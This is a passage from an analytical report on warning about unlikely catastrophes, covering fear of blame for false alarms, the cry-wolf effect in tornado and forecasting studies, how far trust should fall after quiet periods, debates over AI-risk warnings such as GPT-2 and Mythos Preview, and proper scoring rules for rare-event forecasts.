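|---|---|---|
| Americans: willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| Americans: fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| Policymakers: preference between anonymity and signing (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| AI researchers: worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The policymakers preferred anonymity more for the unlikely risk, so higher numbers on their scale apparently mean a stronger preference for signing. If so, they leaned towards signing in both cases.

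All the differences go in the expected direction, but none is large. The studies also made the disaster larger when it was less likely, to keep the expected harm about equal. Some of the fear may therefore come from having to announce that 100 million people could die rather than from the low odds. The 381 Chinese participants who answered the storm questions were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they read about.

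A bigger limitation is that nobody in these studies issued a warning or gave up any income. People often misjudge what they would do under pressure, and a real expert would also have to consider colleagues, an employer and perhaps a confidentiality agreement.

Their fear of blame seems justified. In another of the ten studies, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the disaster hadn't happened. Their work often requires them to judge conduct by what someone knew at the time, so there is little reason to expect the public to be fairer.

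In a related study, Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people pursuing their own goals were more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances were already high. They suggest that people judge an effort in advance by its likely result. If so, warning about an unlikely disaster would also feel like a wasted effort, even before anyone had criticised the warning.

### Why silence is safer

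Suppose a false alarm costs an expert's reputation an amount L. If the catastrophe comes, having warned is worth G, which includes both the credit for warning and the blame avoided by not having stayed silent. An expert who cares only about reputation will warn if

p × G > (1 – p) × L

When the risk is 99%, almost any credit is enough. At 5%, G has to be more than 19 times L, and at 1.5%, more than about 66 times.

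G is more than zero, because people blame those who fail to prevent a disaster. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, had people read about a farmer who spent her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. Readers blamed her considerably more if a flood then killed three people than if the river stayed low. But her choice was visible to everyone. An expert who believed there was a 1.5% risk and told nobody would probably escape all blame.

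Well-known experts may have the most to lose. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) uses a similar calculation for advisers deciding whether to recommend a risky option. It assumes that a visible failure hurts a strong reputation disproportionately, and under that assumption advisers demand better odds as their reputations grow. The model isn't specifically about warnings, but if it applies to them, the experts governments are most likely to believe will be the most reluctant to speak.

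Scientists also risk their standing among colleagues. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), the philosopher Huw Price points out that new catastrophic risks are hard to study, so anyone who identifies one has to speculate. Colleagues may then disapprove of the scientist for both doomsaying and holding unconventional views.

### Making it easier to warn

The easiest remedy is to state the odds. Caviola and colleagues found that when a disaster didn't happen, people trusted the warner more and blamed the warner less if the warning had said how likely the disaster was. Stating the odds also helped in Kneer and Skoczeń's story about the farmer. When an expert witness testified that the chance of a flood had been 5%, the effect of the outcome on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, more than half of the readers still put the chance above 5%, and the improvement was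 smaller in a second story, about a speeding driver.

Describing both possible endings before revealing the real one also helped. It roughly halved the effect on blame in the flood story and left no significant effect in the driving story. A warner could similarly describe in advance how the warning will look if nothing happens, as the astronomers did when they said the odds of an asteroid impact would probably fall. Asking readers to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped less. All these experiments concern harm that nobody prevented, so they are only indirect evidence about false alarms.

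Fewer people may act on a warning that states low odds. An expert who says "1.5%" will also find it harder to claim later to have predicted the epidemic, which is bad for the expert but good for everyone else.

Objective evidence better protects a warner from blame. In one of the ten studies, people were more willing to warn when they had such evidence. If anyone with a telescope can see the asteroid, critics can't easily blame the astronomer for warning about it. Ferguson found a similar pattern among the coaches, whose ratings showed more outcome bias when the objective measures of performance were less complete. But experts who wait for indisputable evidence may warn too late.

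Anonymous channels remove the personal risk, and the virus study suggests that more people would use them. Caviola and colleagues would publish the estimate, the reasoning and some information about the warner's expertise, but not the name. But participants in their experiment knew that decision-makers would take an anonymous warning seriously. A real minister would have more reason for doubt, because the warner could be a crank or a competitor. Anonymity also keeps warners from building a track record, so good forecasters get no credit and careless ones can start afresh.

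A trusted organisation could solve part of this by giving each expert a permanent pseudonym and keeping their real names secret. Readers could then follow each expert's record. But in a small field, colleagues may recognise an expert from the argument alone.

Institutions could also ask experts for risk estimates on a regular schedule, including for unlikely and speculative dangers. An expert who answers a routine question has less reason to fear looking like an alarmist than one who calls a press conference. The expert also has a reason not to understate the danger, because a low estimate will be on record if the catastrophe comes. The idea is promising, but Caviola and colleagues propose it without having tested it. It would take up experts' time, and they might answer carelessly or list so many dangers that nobody reads them all.

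People who sign a joint warning share the blame if nothing happens. Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more likely to warn about an unlikely risk if others had already done so, and their computer simulation showed how a few early warnings can set off many more.

The number of experts who warn the public is a poor guide to the number who are worried. Suppose ten experts are equally worried. The first will speak regardless of what the others do, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will end up warning the public. If the first expert instead has a cautious employer and stays quiet, none of them will, even though all ten are just as worried.

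In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The order of events fits the experiment, but Hubinger might have said the same thing if Coxon had not spoken first.

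The people who speak first tend to be those who think the danger is greatest, so the earliest public estimates will often be too high. A joint statement can correct for this by including more cautious experts, but the signers may agree only on vague wording. Gathering signatures also takes time, and a hundred signatures add little evidence if all the signers rely on the same test result.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

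Outsiders often can't see what a warner knew. Baron and Hershey accept that when people lack this information, the outcome is legitimate evidence about the decision, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive them. In their experiments, they gave participants all the relevant information so that the outcome would not provide such evidence.

Suppose an expert warns of a "serious risk" of catastrophe this year without giving a number, and you think the expert's private evidence was equally likely to point to a 50% chance or a 1.5% chance. If no catastrophe happens that year, the probability that it pointed to 1.5% rises to about 66%. You can then fairly conclude that the warning probably sounded more alarming than the evidence justified. If the expert had published the 1.5% estimate and the evidence for it, you would not have had to guess.

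Researchers have argued for decades about how to tell bias from fair inference. In 1992, Hershey and Baron themselves argued that some research on judging by outcomes had failed to show that it was a bias. *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) replies to that criticism. More recently, the philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that much of the evidence for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, is misguided. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) answers that psychologists often recognise the problem and design their studies to avoid it.

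To try to settle the question, Kneer and Skoczeń showed people both versions of the flood story side by side. Most then blamed the two farmers equally, which suggests that, by their own standards, the outcome shouldn't affect blame. But about half still thought the unlucky farmer deserved a different punishment.

Judging warners by outcomes is most justified when they offer nothing else to judge. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence. Jones also lists earlier predictions from the technology industry and objects that "None of that has come to pass." This is a good objection to Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years, which was a definite forecast with a deadline, but a weak one to anyone who gave a low probability or a distant date.

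Jones suspects that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising. A motive doesn't make a warning false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence. (Jones goes too far in saying that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. Anthropic had reported in August that AI was significantly speeding up its research.)

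In *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Katja Grace recalls people asking whether AI safety researchers had "cried wolf" about some earlier GPT model. She was tempted to assure them that she couldn't remember anyone doing this, but she thinks that answer accepts the premise that even one such warning would be shameful. She also doesn't want to give an alarmist "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms".

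Caviola and colleagues observe that doomsday cults rarely announce a 1% chance of the world ending on a given date, so a modest probability may be a sign of a careful warner. But if listeners excused everyone who gave a low number, careless alarmists could say "1%" too, and a low number would no longer be a sign of care. It would be better to excuse a failed warning only if the warner had recorded the probability, the time period and the evidence beforehand, and the evidence supported the probability. If some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, an independent reviewer could check it before the outcome is known.

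## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

False alarms can damage the warner's reputation. If people also stop responding to warnings after a few false alarms, more of them will die when a disaster comes. Psychologists call this drop in response the *cry-wolf effect*.

Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory by telling people to expect a painful shock and then cancelling it. He found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect, and some have found none.

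### Two forecasting games

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the 354 students paid $1,000 in game money each time they salted, and $5,000 if they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised some students to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above a threshold, which differed between groups.

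The cost-loss ratio was 20%, so the best threshold was also 20%. With that threshold, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. A lower threshold raised this to 38 out of 56 (68%), and students in that group trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions. Reducing false alarms slightly below 64% made no significant difference. Telling students the chance of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

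The students who received the extra false alarms had good reason to ignore some of the advice, because following it meant salting when that cost more than it saved. The study also tested fewer false alarms only weakly, since the rate fell by just four points, to 60%. When LeClerc and Joslyn reduced the rate much further, decisions got worse again, probably because many freezing nights then came without a warning. This result counts against Roulston and Smith's idea that forecasters should sometimes warn less often to keep people listening.

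The chances of freezing in this game ranged from 8% to 51%, so the results may not apply to a 1.5% risk. In an earlier version, when the probability of freezing was barely high enough to justify salting, students who saw that probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. Giving a low number may therefore preserve trust in the warner but persuade fewer people to act.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a larger game with 2,000 people in the UK. In each of ten seasons, players had 500 points and could lose them all to extreme weather. They saw a forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and said how much they would pay for complete protection. One group had accurate forecasts. Another group had forecasts that often exaggerated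 the risk, and nearly half of that group's first nine seasons ended in a false alarm.

In the tenth season, players who received a warning offered an average of 330 points if their forecasts had been accurate and 305 if they had seen many false alarms. This cry-wolf effect was small but persistent, since false alarms in the first few seasons reduced the final offer about as much as recent ones. The forecast probability had a larger effect, and players who had seen many false alarms still offered more when it was higher.

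If anything, those players lost too little trust. Only about two-fifths of their warnings had come true, compared with three-quarters in the accurate group. Someone who had worked this out and cared only about average winnings would have offered roughly 40% less, but these players offered only 8% less. They had just nine seasons to work it out, which is a short time. A third group, whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons, offered more than the accurate group with or without a warning.

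### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different false alarm rates in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the rate, roughly the difference between a typical area and a fairly bad one, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most worrying evidence for the cry-wolf effect, but it is indirect, because casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

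For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. For every ten points higher a county's false alarm rate was, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Only 11% of the households they called took part, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

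Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who *believed* that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten-point increase in the rate they perceived.

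The best-known study of hurricane false alarms is by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who surveyed coastal residents after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996. Both storms threatened South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found that the false alarm for Bertha had little influence on whether people evacuated for Fran, and Trainor and colleagues count this among several studies that found no cry-wolf effect. People may forgive false alarms more easily for hurricanes than for tornadoes because they can follow a hurricane on television for days and see why it missed them, while a tornado warning usually expires without any explanation.

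### Actual and perceived false alarm rates

The tornado results are less contradictory than they look, because the false alarm rate people perceive is almost unrelated to the actual rate. Lim and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two. Their respondents guessed that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, but the average in their counties was about 87%.

People have little chance to learn how often warnings are false alarms. The US National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be one, and people disagree about what counts. Of Trainor and colleagues' respondents, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described it as a warning with no good basis, and some of them thought forecasters were lying. A family might also count a warning as a false alarm if the tornado struck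 the next town, though forecasters would count that warning as correct.

People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the actual rate. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who perceived more errors trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. A survey cannot easily show whether perceived errors reduce trust or distrust makes people see more errors.

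Acting on warnings may also make people notice false alarms. Someone who spent an hour in a cellar for nothing will remember the false alarm, while someone who ignored the siren may not. That could explain Lim and colleagues' odd result even if false alarms don't make anyone more careful.

The actual false alarm rate could still influence people who can't state it, since habits can form without anyone keeping count. Or the rate could be a proxy for something else, such as weaker local tornadoes, which give people less reason to shelter. Lim and colleagues also had little chance of detecting an effect, because false alarm rates were high almost everywhere they studied. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm.

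Distrust is only one reason for ignoring a warning. *Rethinking warning compliance and complacency* points out that people often blame complacency when residents don't shelter, but few researchers have checked whether residents are complacent. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they hadn't acted, about three times as many said the storm was no threat to them as said the alert was inaccurate. In Japan, people were less willing to take most precautions at the next earthquake advisory, but most people still wanted the advisories to continue.

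A faulty alarm, however, can make people stop responding. In July 2020, a siren in the small town of Carnation, Washington, falsely announced that the dam upstream had failed. Residents fled, and some thought they were about to die. Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. Nautilus reports that whenever the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

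Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and a malfunction sets off its warning siren twice a year. Only about one alarm in 20,000 would then be real. Residents would be right to give the siren very little weight, because nearly all its alarms have nothing to do with the state of the dam.

### How much trust to withdraw

If someone who gives a warning has stated a probability, listeners can calculate how much trust to withdraw. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of whether sending new weapons to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a tactical nuclear weapon. Under one theory, the chance is 2% for each new type of weapon, and under another it is zero. Suppose you think the theories equally likely at first, and three new types arrive without a nuclear attack. The chance of that under the first theory is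 0.98³, or 94%, so your belief in it should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

The calculation comes out very differently for a warner who claimed a 50% chance each time. This table assumes that you started with even odds between the warner and someone who saw no risk at all:

| Warner's stated risk per step | Belief in the warner after 3 quiet steps | Your estimate for the next step | Belief after 10 quiet steps | Your estimate for the next step |
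|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 0.97% | 45% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 42% | 4.2% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

After three quiet steps, you should have lost most of your trust in the person who said 50%. But your estimate of the danger should still be higher than if you had listened to the person who said 2%, because even an 11% chance that the first person is right leaves a 5.6% risk. You can therefore think a warning is probably wrong and still have good reason to take precautions. After ten quiet steps, you should give the 50% warning almost no weight, but the 2% warning nearly as much as you did at the start.

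A warner who gives no number can't be checked this way. "This could be the step that does it" is compatible with both 50% and 0.001%. If the step passes without catastrophe, the warner can always claim to have meant a small probability, so listeners never learn how much less to trust the warner. They are better off relying on their own estimate from the start and changing it only in response to evidence they can examine.

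### Does this excuse endless warnings?

If three steps without a catastrophe barely count against a 2% warning, someone could go on giving such warnings forever. Alexander considers this objection through an invented character, Penny Panic, who says before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. The party wins several times and democracy survives, so it seems that people should eventually stop listening to her.

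Alexander answers that they should, quickly if she says 98% and slowly if she says 2%. If she gave them no new evidence, they should keep the estimate they had before she spoke.

He also distinguishes her from someone who warns about a danger that grows with each step. His example is a doctor whose patient takes larger and larger doses of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, then gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time the patient is fine. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

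To see what the patient got wrong, suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at all these doses, and a 50% chance that it has a fatal dose somewhere between 0 and 1,000 mg, with every value equally likely.

| Next dose | Chance that the drug has a fatal dose in this range | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 50% | 5% |
| 250 mg | 47% | 8% |
| 500 mg | 43% | 14% |
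| 1,000 mg | 33% | 33% |

Each safe dose is evidence that the drug is harmless, so the patient is right to become more sceptical of the doctor's general view. But each new dose is more dangerous than the one before. This is partly because the increases get larger, but even with equal increases of 100 mg the risk would rise from 5% for the first dose to 9% for the last.

This reply depends on a good reason to think the danger is growing, and Penny could claim to have one too. A warner who uses this reply should be able to point to something measurable, like the dose, and explain why more of it means more risk.

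Warnings that don't come true can also count heavily against someone who gives low probabilities, but only after many warnings. A person who gives 50 separate warnings of 2% implies that about one of the events will happen. If 150 such warnings are accurate and independent, the chance that none comes true is only about 5%. For a yearly risk of 1.5%, building up a record that strong would take longer than a human lifetime.

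### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

People who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf often begin with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially released only a much smaller version, saying that people could use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. News outlets exaggerated this in headlines about an AI that was "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

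OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People later used better models in the ways OpenAI had warned about. In May 2024 OpenAI reported disrupting five covert influence operations that used its models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using them.

OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could cause harm, but many people took this as a prediction that it would. A year without a flood of fake news would disprove a prediction that the model will cause one that year, but not a warning that people could use it that way. To rebut the warning, critics had to show that the model wasn't good enough, or that people could already do the same thing as easily without it. They had a reasonable case on both points, because GPT-2's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs and propagandists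 could already hire writers cheaply.

A developer that holds back a model also implies that the odds of harm are high enough to justify the delay, even if it doesn't state them. With GPT-2, researchers had to wait nine months, so a small chance of serious misuse could have justified holding it back. OpenAI never published a probability, so nobody can say whether its judgement was good.

### Later models and Mythos

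In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Companies trained more powerful models without pausing, and no catastrophe followed. In late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world.

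But neither the letter nor the statement said that the next model would cause a catastrophe, or gave a date for one. If an advocate had put the risk at 1% for each major release and a sceptic had put it at zero, a listener who began by thinking them equally likely to be right would still give the advocate a 45% chance after 20 releases without a catastrophe. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did expect AI to surpass human intelligence within a set period, but it was 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast a failure before 2043.

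The critics have a better case against some proposed rules. Alexander describes opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, who complained that campaigners had worried about models of one size, then about models ten times larger, and then about models ten times larger again. He compares the campaigners to the doctor. The comparison works if the campaigners said each time that nobody had yet shown the model to be safe. But a few people set limits below the size of models already in wide use without disaster, and the comparison doesn't justify those limits.

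AI capabilities are growing measurably, which makes AI more like the drug than like Penny's elections. But a more capable model is not always riskier, because safeguards can improve too. Someone who says the risk rises with each release has to consider both capabilities and safeguards.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave access only to selected organisations. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to repair their systems first. Sceptics compared this to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and suspected a marketing campaign. But Anthropic's claim was easier to check than OpenAI's had been, because software maintainers can see whether a reported flaw is real.

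Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's test (described earlier) later gave some support to the concern about what such models can do. But the usual safeguards were off during the test, so the result doesn't show that releasing Mythos Preview in April would have caused serious harm. The lack of a disaster that spring doesn't show that the warning was false either, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to prevent one.

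### Do developers profit from alarming claims?

Listeners should give a developer's warning less weight if it also serves as advertising, as some critics suspect. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. If an independent laboratory would raise the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, its alarm should raise your estimate to about 32%. If the developer would also raise the alarm for 90% of dangerous models, but for 60% of harmless ones because it likes the publicity, its alarm should raise your estimate to only about 7%.

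A profit motive is therefore a good reason to give a warning less weight, but not to treat the warning as evidence of safety. The discount should be smaller if the warning costs the developer money. A company that keeps a finished model off the market gives up sales, which it would be less likely to do for publicity alone. Holding the model back is weaker evidence that the warning is sincere if the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway, or could charge a few customers a high price for early access.

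Developers also have reasons to play down danger, since they want customers to trust their products and governments not to interfere. METR, for example, judged that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anyone who discounts a developer's warnings because of its commercial interests should discount its reassurances too.

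## What scoring rules can show about rare events

Once a forecaster has stated a probability, listeners can grade it with a formula instead of classing it as a hit or a false alarm. Organisers of forecasting tournaments grade every forecast this way and average the grades.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters expect the best score when they state what they really believe. Other formulas can reward them for hiding small risks. Suppose forecasters lost points equal to the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believed that the risk of an epidemic was 1.5% would expect to lose about 0.030 points by saying so, but only 0.015 by saying 0%.

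### Two proper scores

The *Brier score* is the square of the same gap, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 – p)² + (1 – q)p² = (p – q)² + q(1 – q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 – q), and (p – q)² is smallest when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy.

The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 – q) ln(1 – p), which is highest when p equals q.

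In the running example, the scores for a single year are:

| Forecast and outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3%, quiet year | 0.000009 | –0.003 |
| 1.5%, quiet year | 0.000225 | –0.015 |
| 0.3%, epidemic | 0.994 | –5.81 |
| 1.5%, epidemic | 0.970 | –4.20 |

The lower forecast scores slightly better in every quiet year, but the higher one scores so much better in an epidemic year that one epidemic offsets about 110 quiet years under the Brier score and 133 under the logarithmic score.

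The two scores can rank forecasters differently because the Brier score depends on the difference between probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends more on their ratio. Suppose four epidemics happen in 500 years, a rate of 0.8%. The 0.3% forecaster gets the better Brier score, because that forecast was off by 0.5 percentage points and the 1.5% forecast was off by 0.7. The 1.5% forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, because that forecast was too high by a factor of 1.9 and the 0.3% forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7.

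This means the Brier score penalizes people only lightly for ignoring small risks. If the true risk is 1.5%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 3%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who said zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, and no later forecasts can make up for it. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favors it for decisions about unlikely events with severe consequences.

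In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025) describes a proper score that would work as a salary for an earthquake forecaster. In each period, the forecaster loses a share of the usual pay equal to the stated probability of an earthquake. If an earthquake happens, the forecaster also loses the usual pay multiplied by minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs almost a tenth of the usual pay, but if an earthquake then happens, the further loss is 2.3 times the usual pay instead of 13.8 times.

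Even a proper score stops encouraging honesty if the forecaster's reward isn't proportional to it. MacKay warns against bonuses for passing a threshold and against winner-takes-all prizes. In a one-year contest between the two forecasters in the running example, the one who says 0.3% has a 98.5% chance of winning even if the risk really is 1.5%, so anyone who wants the prize has a reason to report a lower risk than everyone else.

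### How long the record has to be

Differences in logarithmic score convert directly into the evidence ratios used throughout this report. A lead of 3.0 corresponds to a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the leading forecaster, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Each quiet year adds 0.0121 to the 0.3% forecaster's lead, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 250 quiet years in a row. Even if the risk really is 0.3% a year, the chance of going that long without an epidemic is slightly less than even.

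Now suppose the 1.5% forecaster is right. That forecaster has the better Brier score only if epidemics come in more than 0.9% of years, the midpoint between the two forecasts. On average they will come in 1.5% of years, but an unlucky run could bring fewer. For a 95% chance of avoiding such a run, the expected number of epidemics has to be about 1.645 standard deviations above the break-even number. Over n years, that means

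0.015n – 0.009n = 1.645 × √(n × 0.015 × 0.985)

which gives roughly 1,100 years. The break-even rate for the logarithmic score is lower, about 0.75%, so that score needs only about 700 years. (Both figures are approximate, because epidemics come in whole numbers.)

Over shorter periods, the wrong forecaster is often ahead:

| Length of record | Chance that 0.3% has the better Brier score, if 1.5% is right | The same for the logarithmic score |
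|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 10 years | 86% | 86% |
| 46 years | 50% | 50% |
| 100 years | 22% | 22% |
| 500 years | 13% | 6% |

Keeping score for 1,100 years is impractical, and the risk would not stay constant over that time. Getting an answer sooner requires scoring something other than the epidemic itself.

The number of epidemics matters more than the number of years. At an annual probability of 1.5%, about 17 epidemics would be expected in 1,100 years, and those 17 provide most of the information. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports simulations in which adding events made statistical tests better at detecting a relationship, but adding cases without the event did not. A forecaster who covers many places at once can therefore learn faster than one who forecasts a single global event each year.

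### The rule of three

Years without a human-caused epidemic can still put a ceiling on the yearly risk. If that risk is p, the chance of n such years in a row is (1 – p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This result, called the *rule of three*, approximates the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk. For fifty years without an epidemic, it gives the 6% ceiling mentioned earlier.

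| Quiet years | Upper limit on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The approximation is good once n is above about 30. After ten quiet years it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

Drug-safety researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Both questions apply to epidemics. If people might mistake a human-caused epidemic for a natural one, some years counted as having no human-caused epidemic may have had one. Only years at the current level of risk count towards n. If a new AI system raised the risk last January, n is 1 this January, and the exact calculation rules out only yearly risks above 95%.

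The limit is also easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators tell drug companies to use the rule for side effects that people report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are. Similarly, 50 years without the event are compatible with a risk of up to 6%, but they give no reason to think the risk is near 6%.

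### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that track records can't expose people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

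Their result is easy to check. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. G makes mistakes only on the 1% of questions where the true probability p is below ε, and each of those costs G an average of (ε – p)² by the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is

∫₀^ε (ε – p)² dp = ε³/3

or about 0.00000033 per question. The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

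These advantages are tiny compared with the variation in scores due to luck. The score on a single question has a standard deviation σ of about 0.2 under the Brier score and 0.5 under the logarithmic score, mostly because of questions with middling probabilities. If each forecaster answers N questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2/N). To be detected, F's advantage has to be 1.645 times that, which requires about 2 billion questions under the logarithmic score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they dropped the constants and kept only the powers of ε, so if anything they understated their case.

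But nearly all of this luck comes from giving F and G different questions. MacKay points out that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different sets of events. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them and get identical scores, so the luck on those questions cancels. All that remains is the luck on the questions where they disagree:

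| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions needed if F and G answer different ones | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Questions needed if they answer the same ones | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |

So roughly 100,000 shared questions would be enough. About 99,000 of them would not help distinguish F from G, because F and G give the same answers. A tournament that asked only about risks below 1% would need around 1,000 questions, and the event would happen in about five of them.

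More serious exaggeration would show up sooner. Suppose G says 1% on each of 300 unrelated questions where F says one in a million, and none of the events happens. That outcome is about 20 times as likely under F's forecasts as under G's. Systematic overestimation of such risks can therefore sometimes be detected, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling it "simply empirically undetectable".

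Their argument still applies to the usual kind of track record, which mixes many kinds of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others gets about 0.1, which is better. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is good at small probabilities.

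Shared questions also don't help much with AI extinction, because nobody can ask 300 questions about it. A tournament could ask about dam failures and plane crashes instead, but the reference-class objection applies again, since someone who is good at forecasting dam failures may know nothing about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score inflates estimates. Because it penalizes underestimates so heavily, they think uncertain forecasters should choose the high end of their range. But under a proper score, the best choice is the average of the range, weighted by likelihood, as they acknowledge in a note to their essay. That average can be well above the most likely figure without being an exaggeration, as in the earlier example of an evaluator who becomes less certain.

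### How seismologists keep score

Seismologists can collect many more shared questions than epidemic forecasters can. They divide a region into small cells, and for each cell, every forecaster gives the probability of at least one earthquake. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, compares these forecasts with what happens next.

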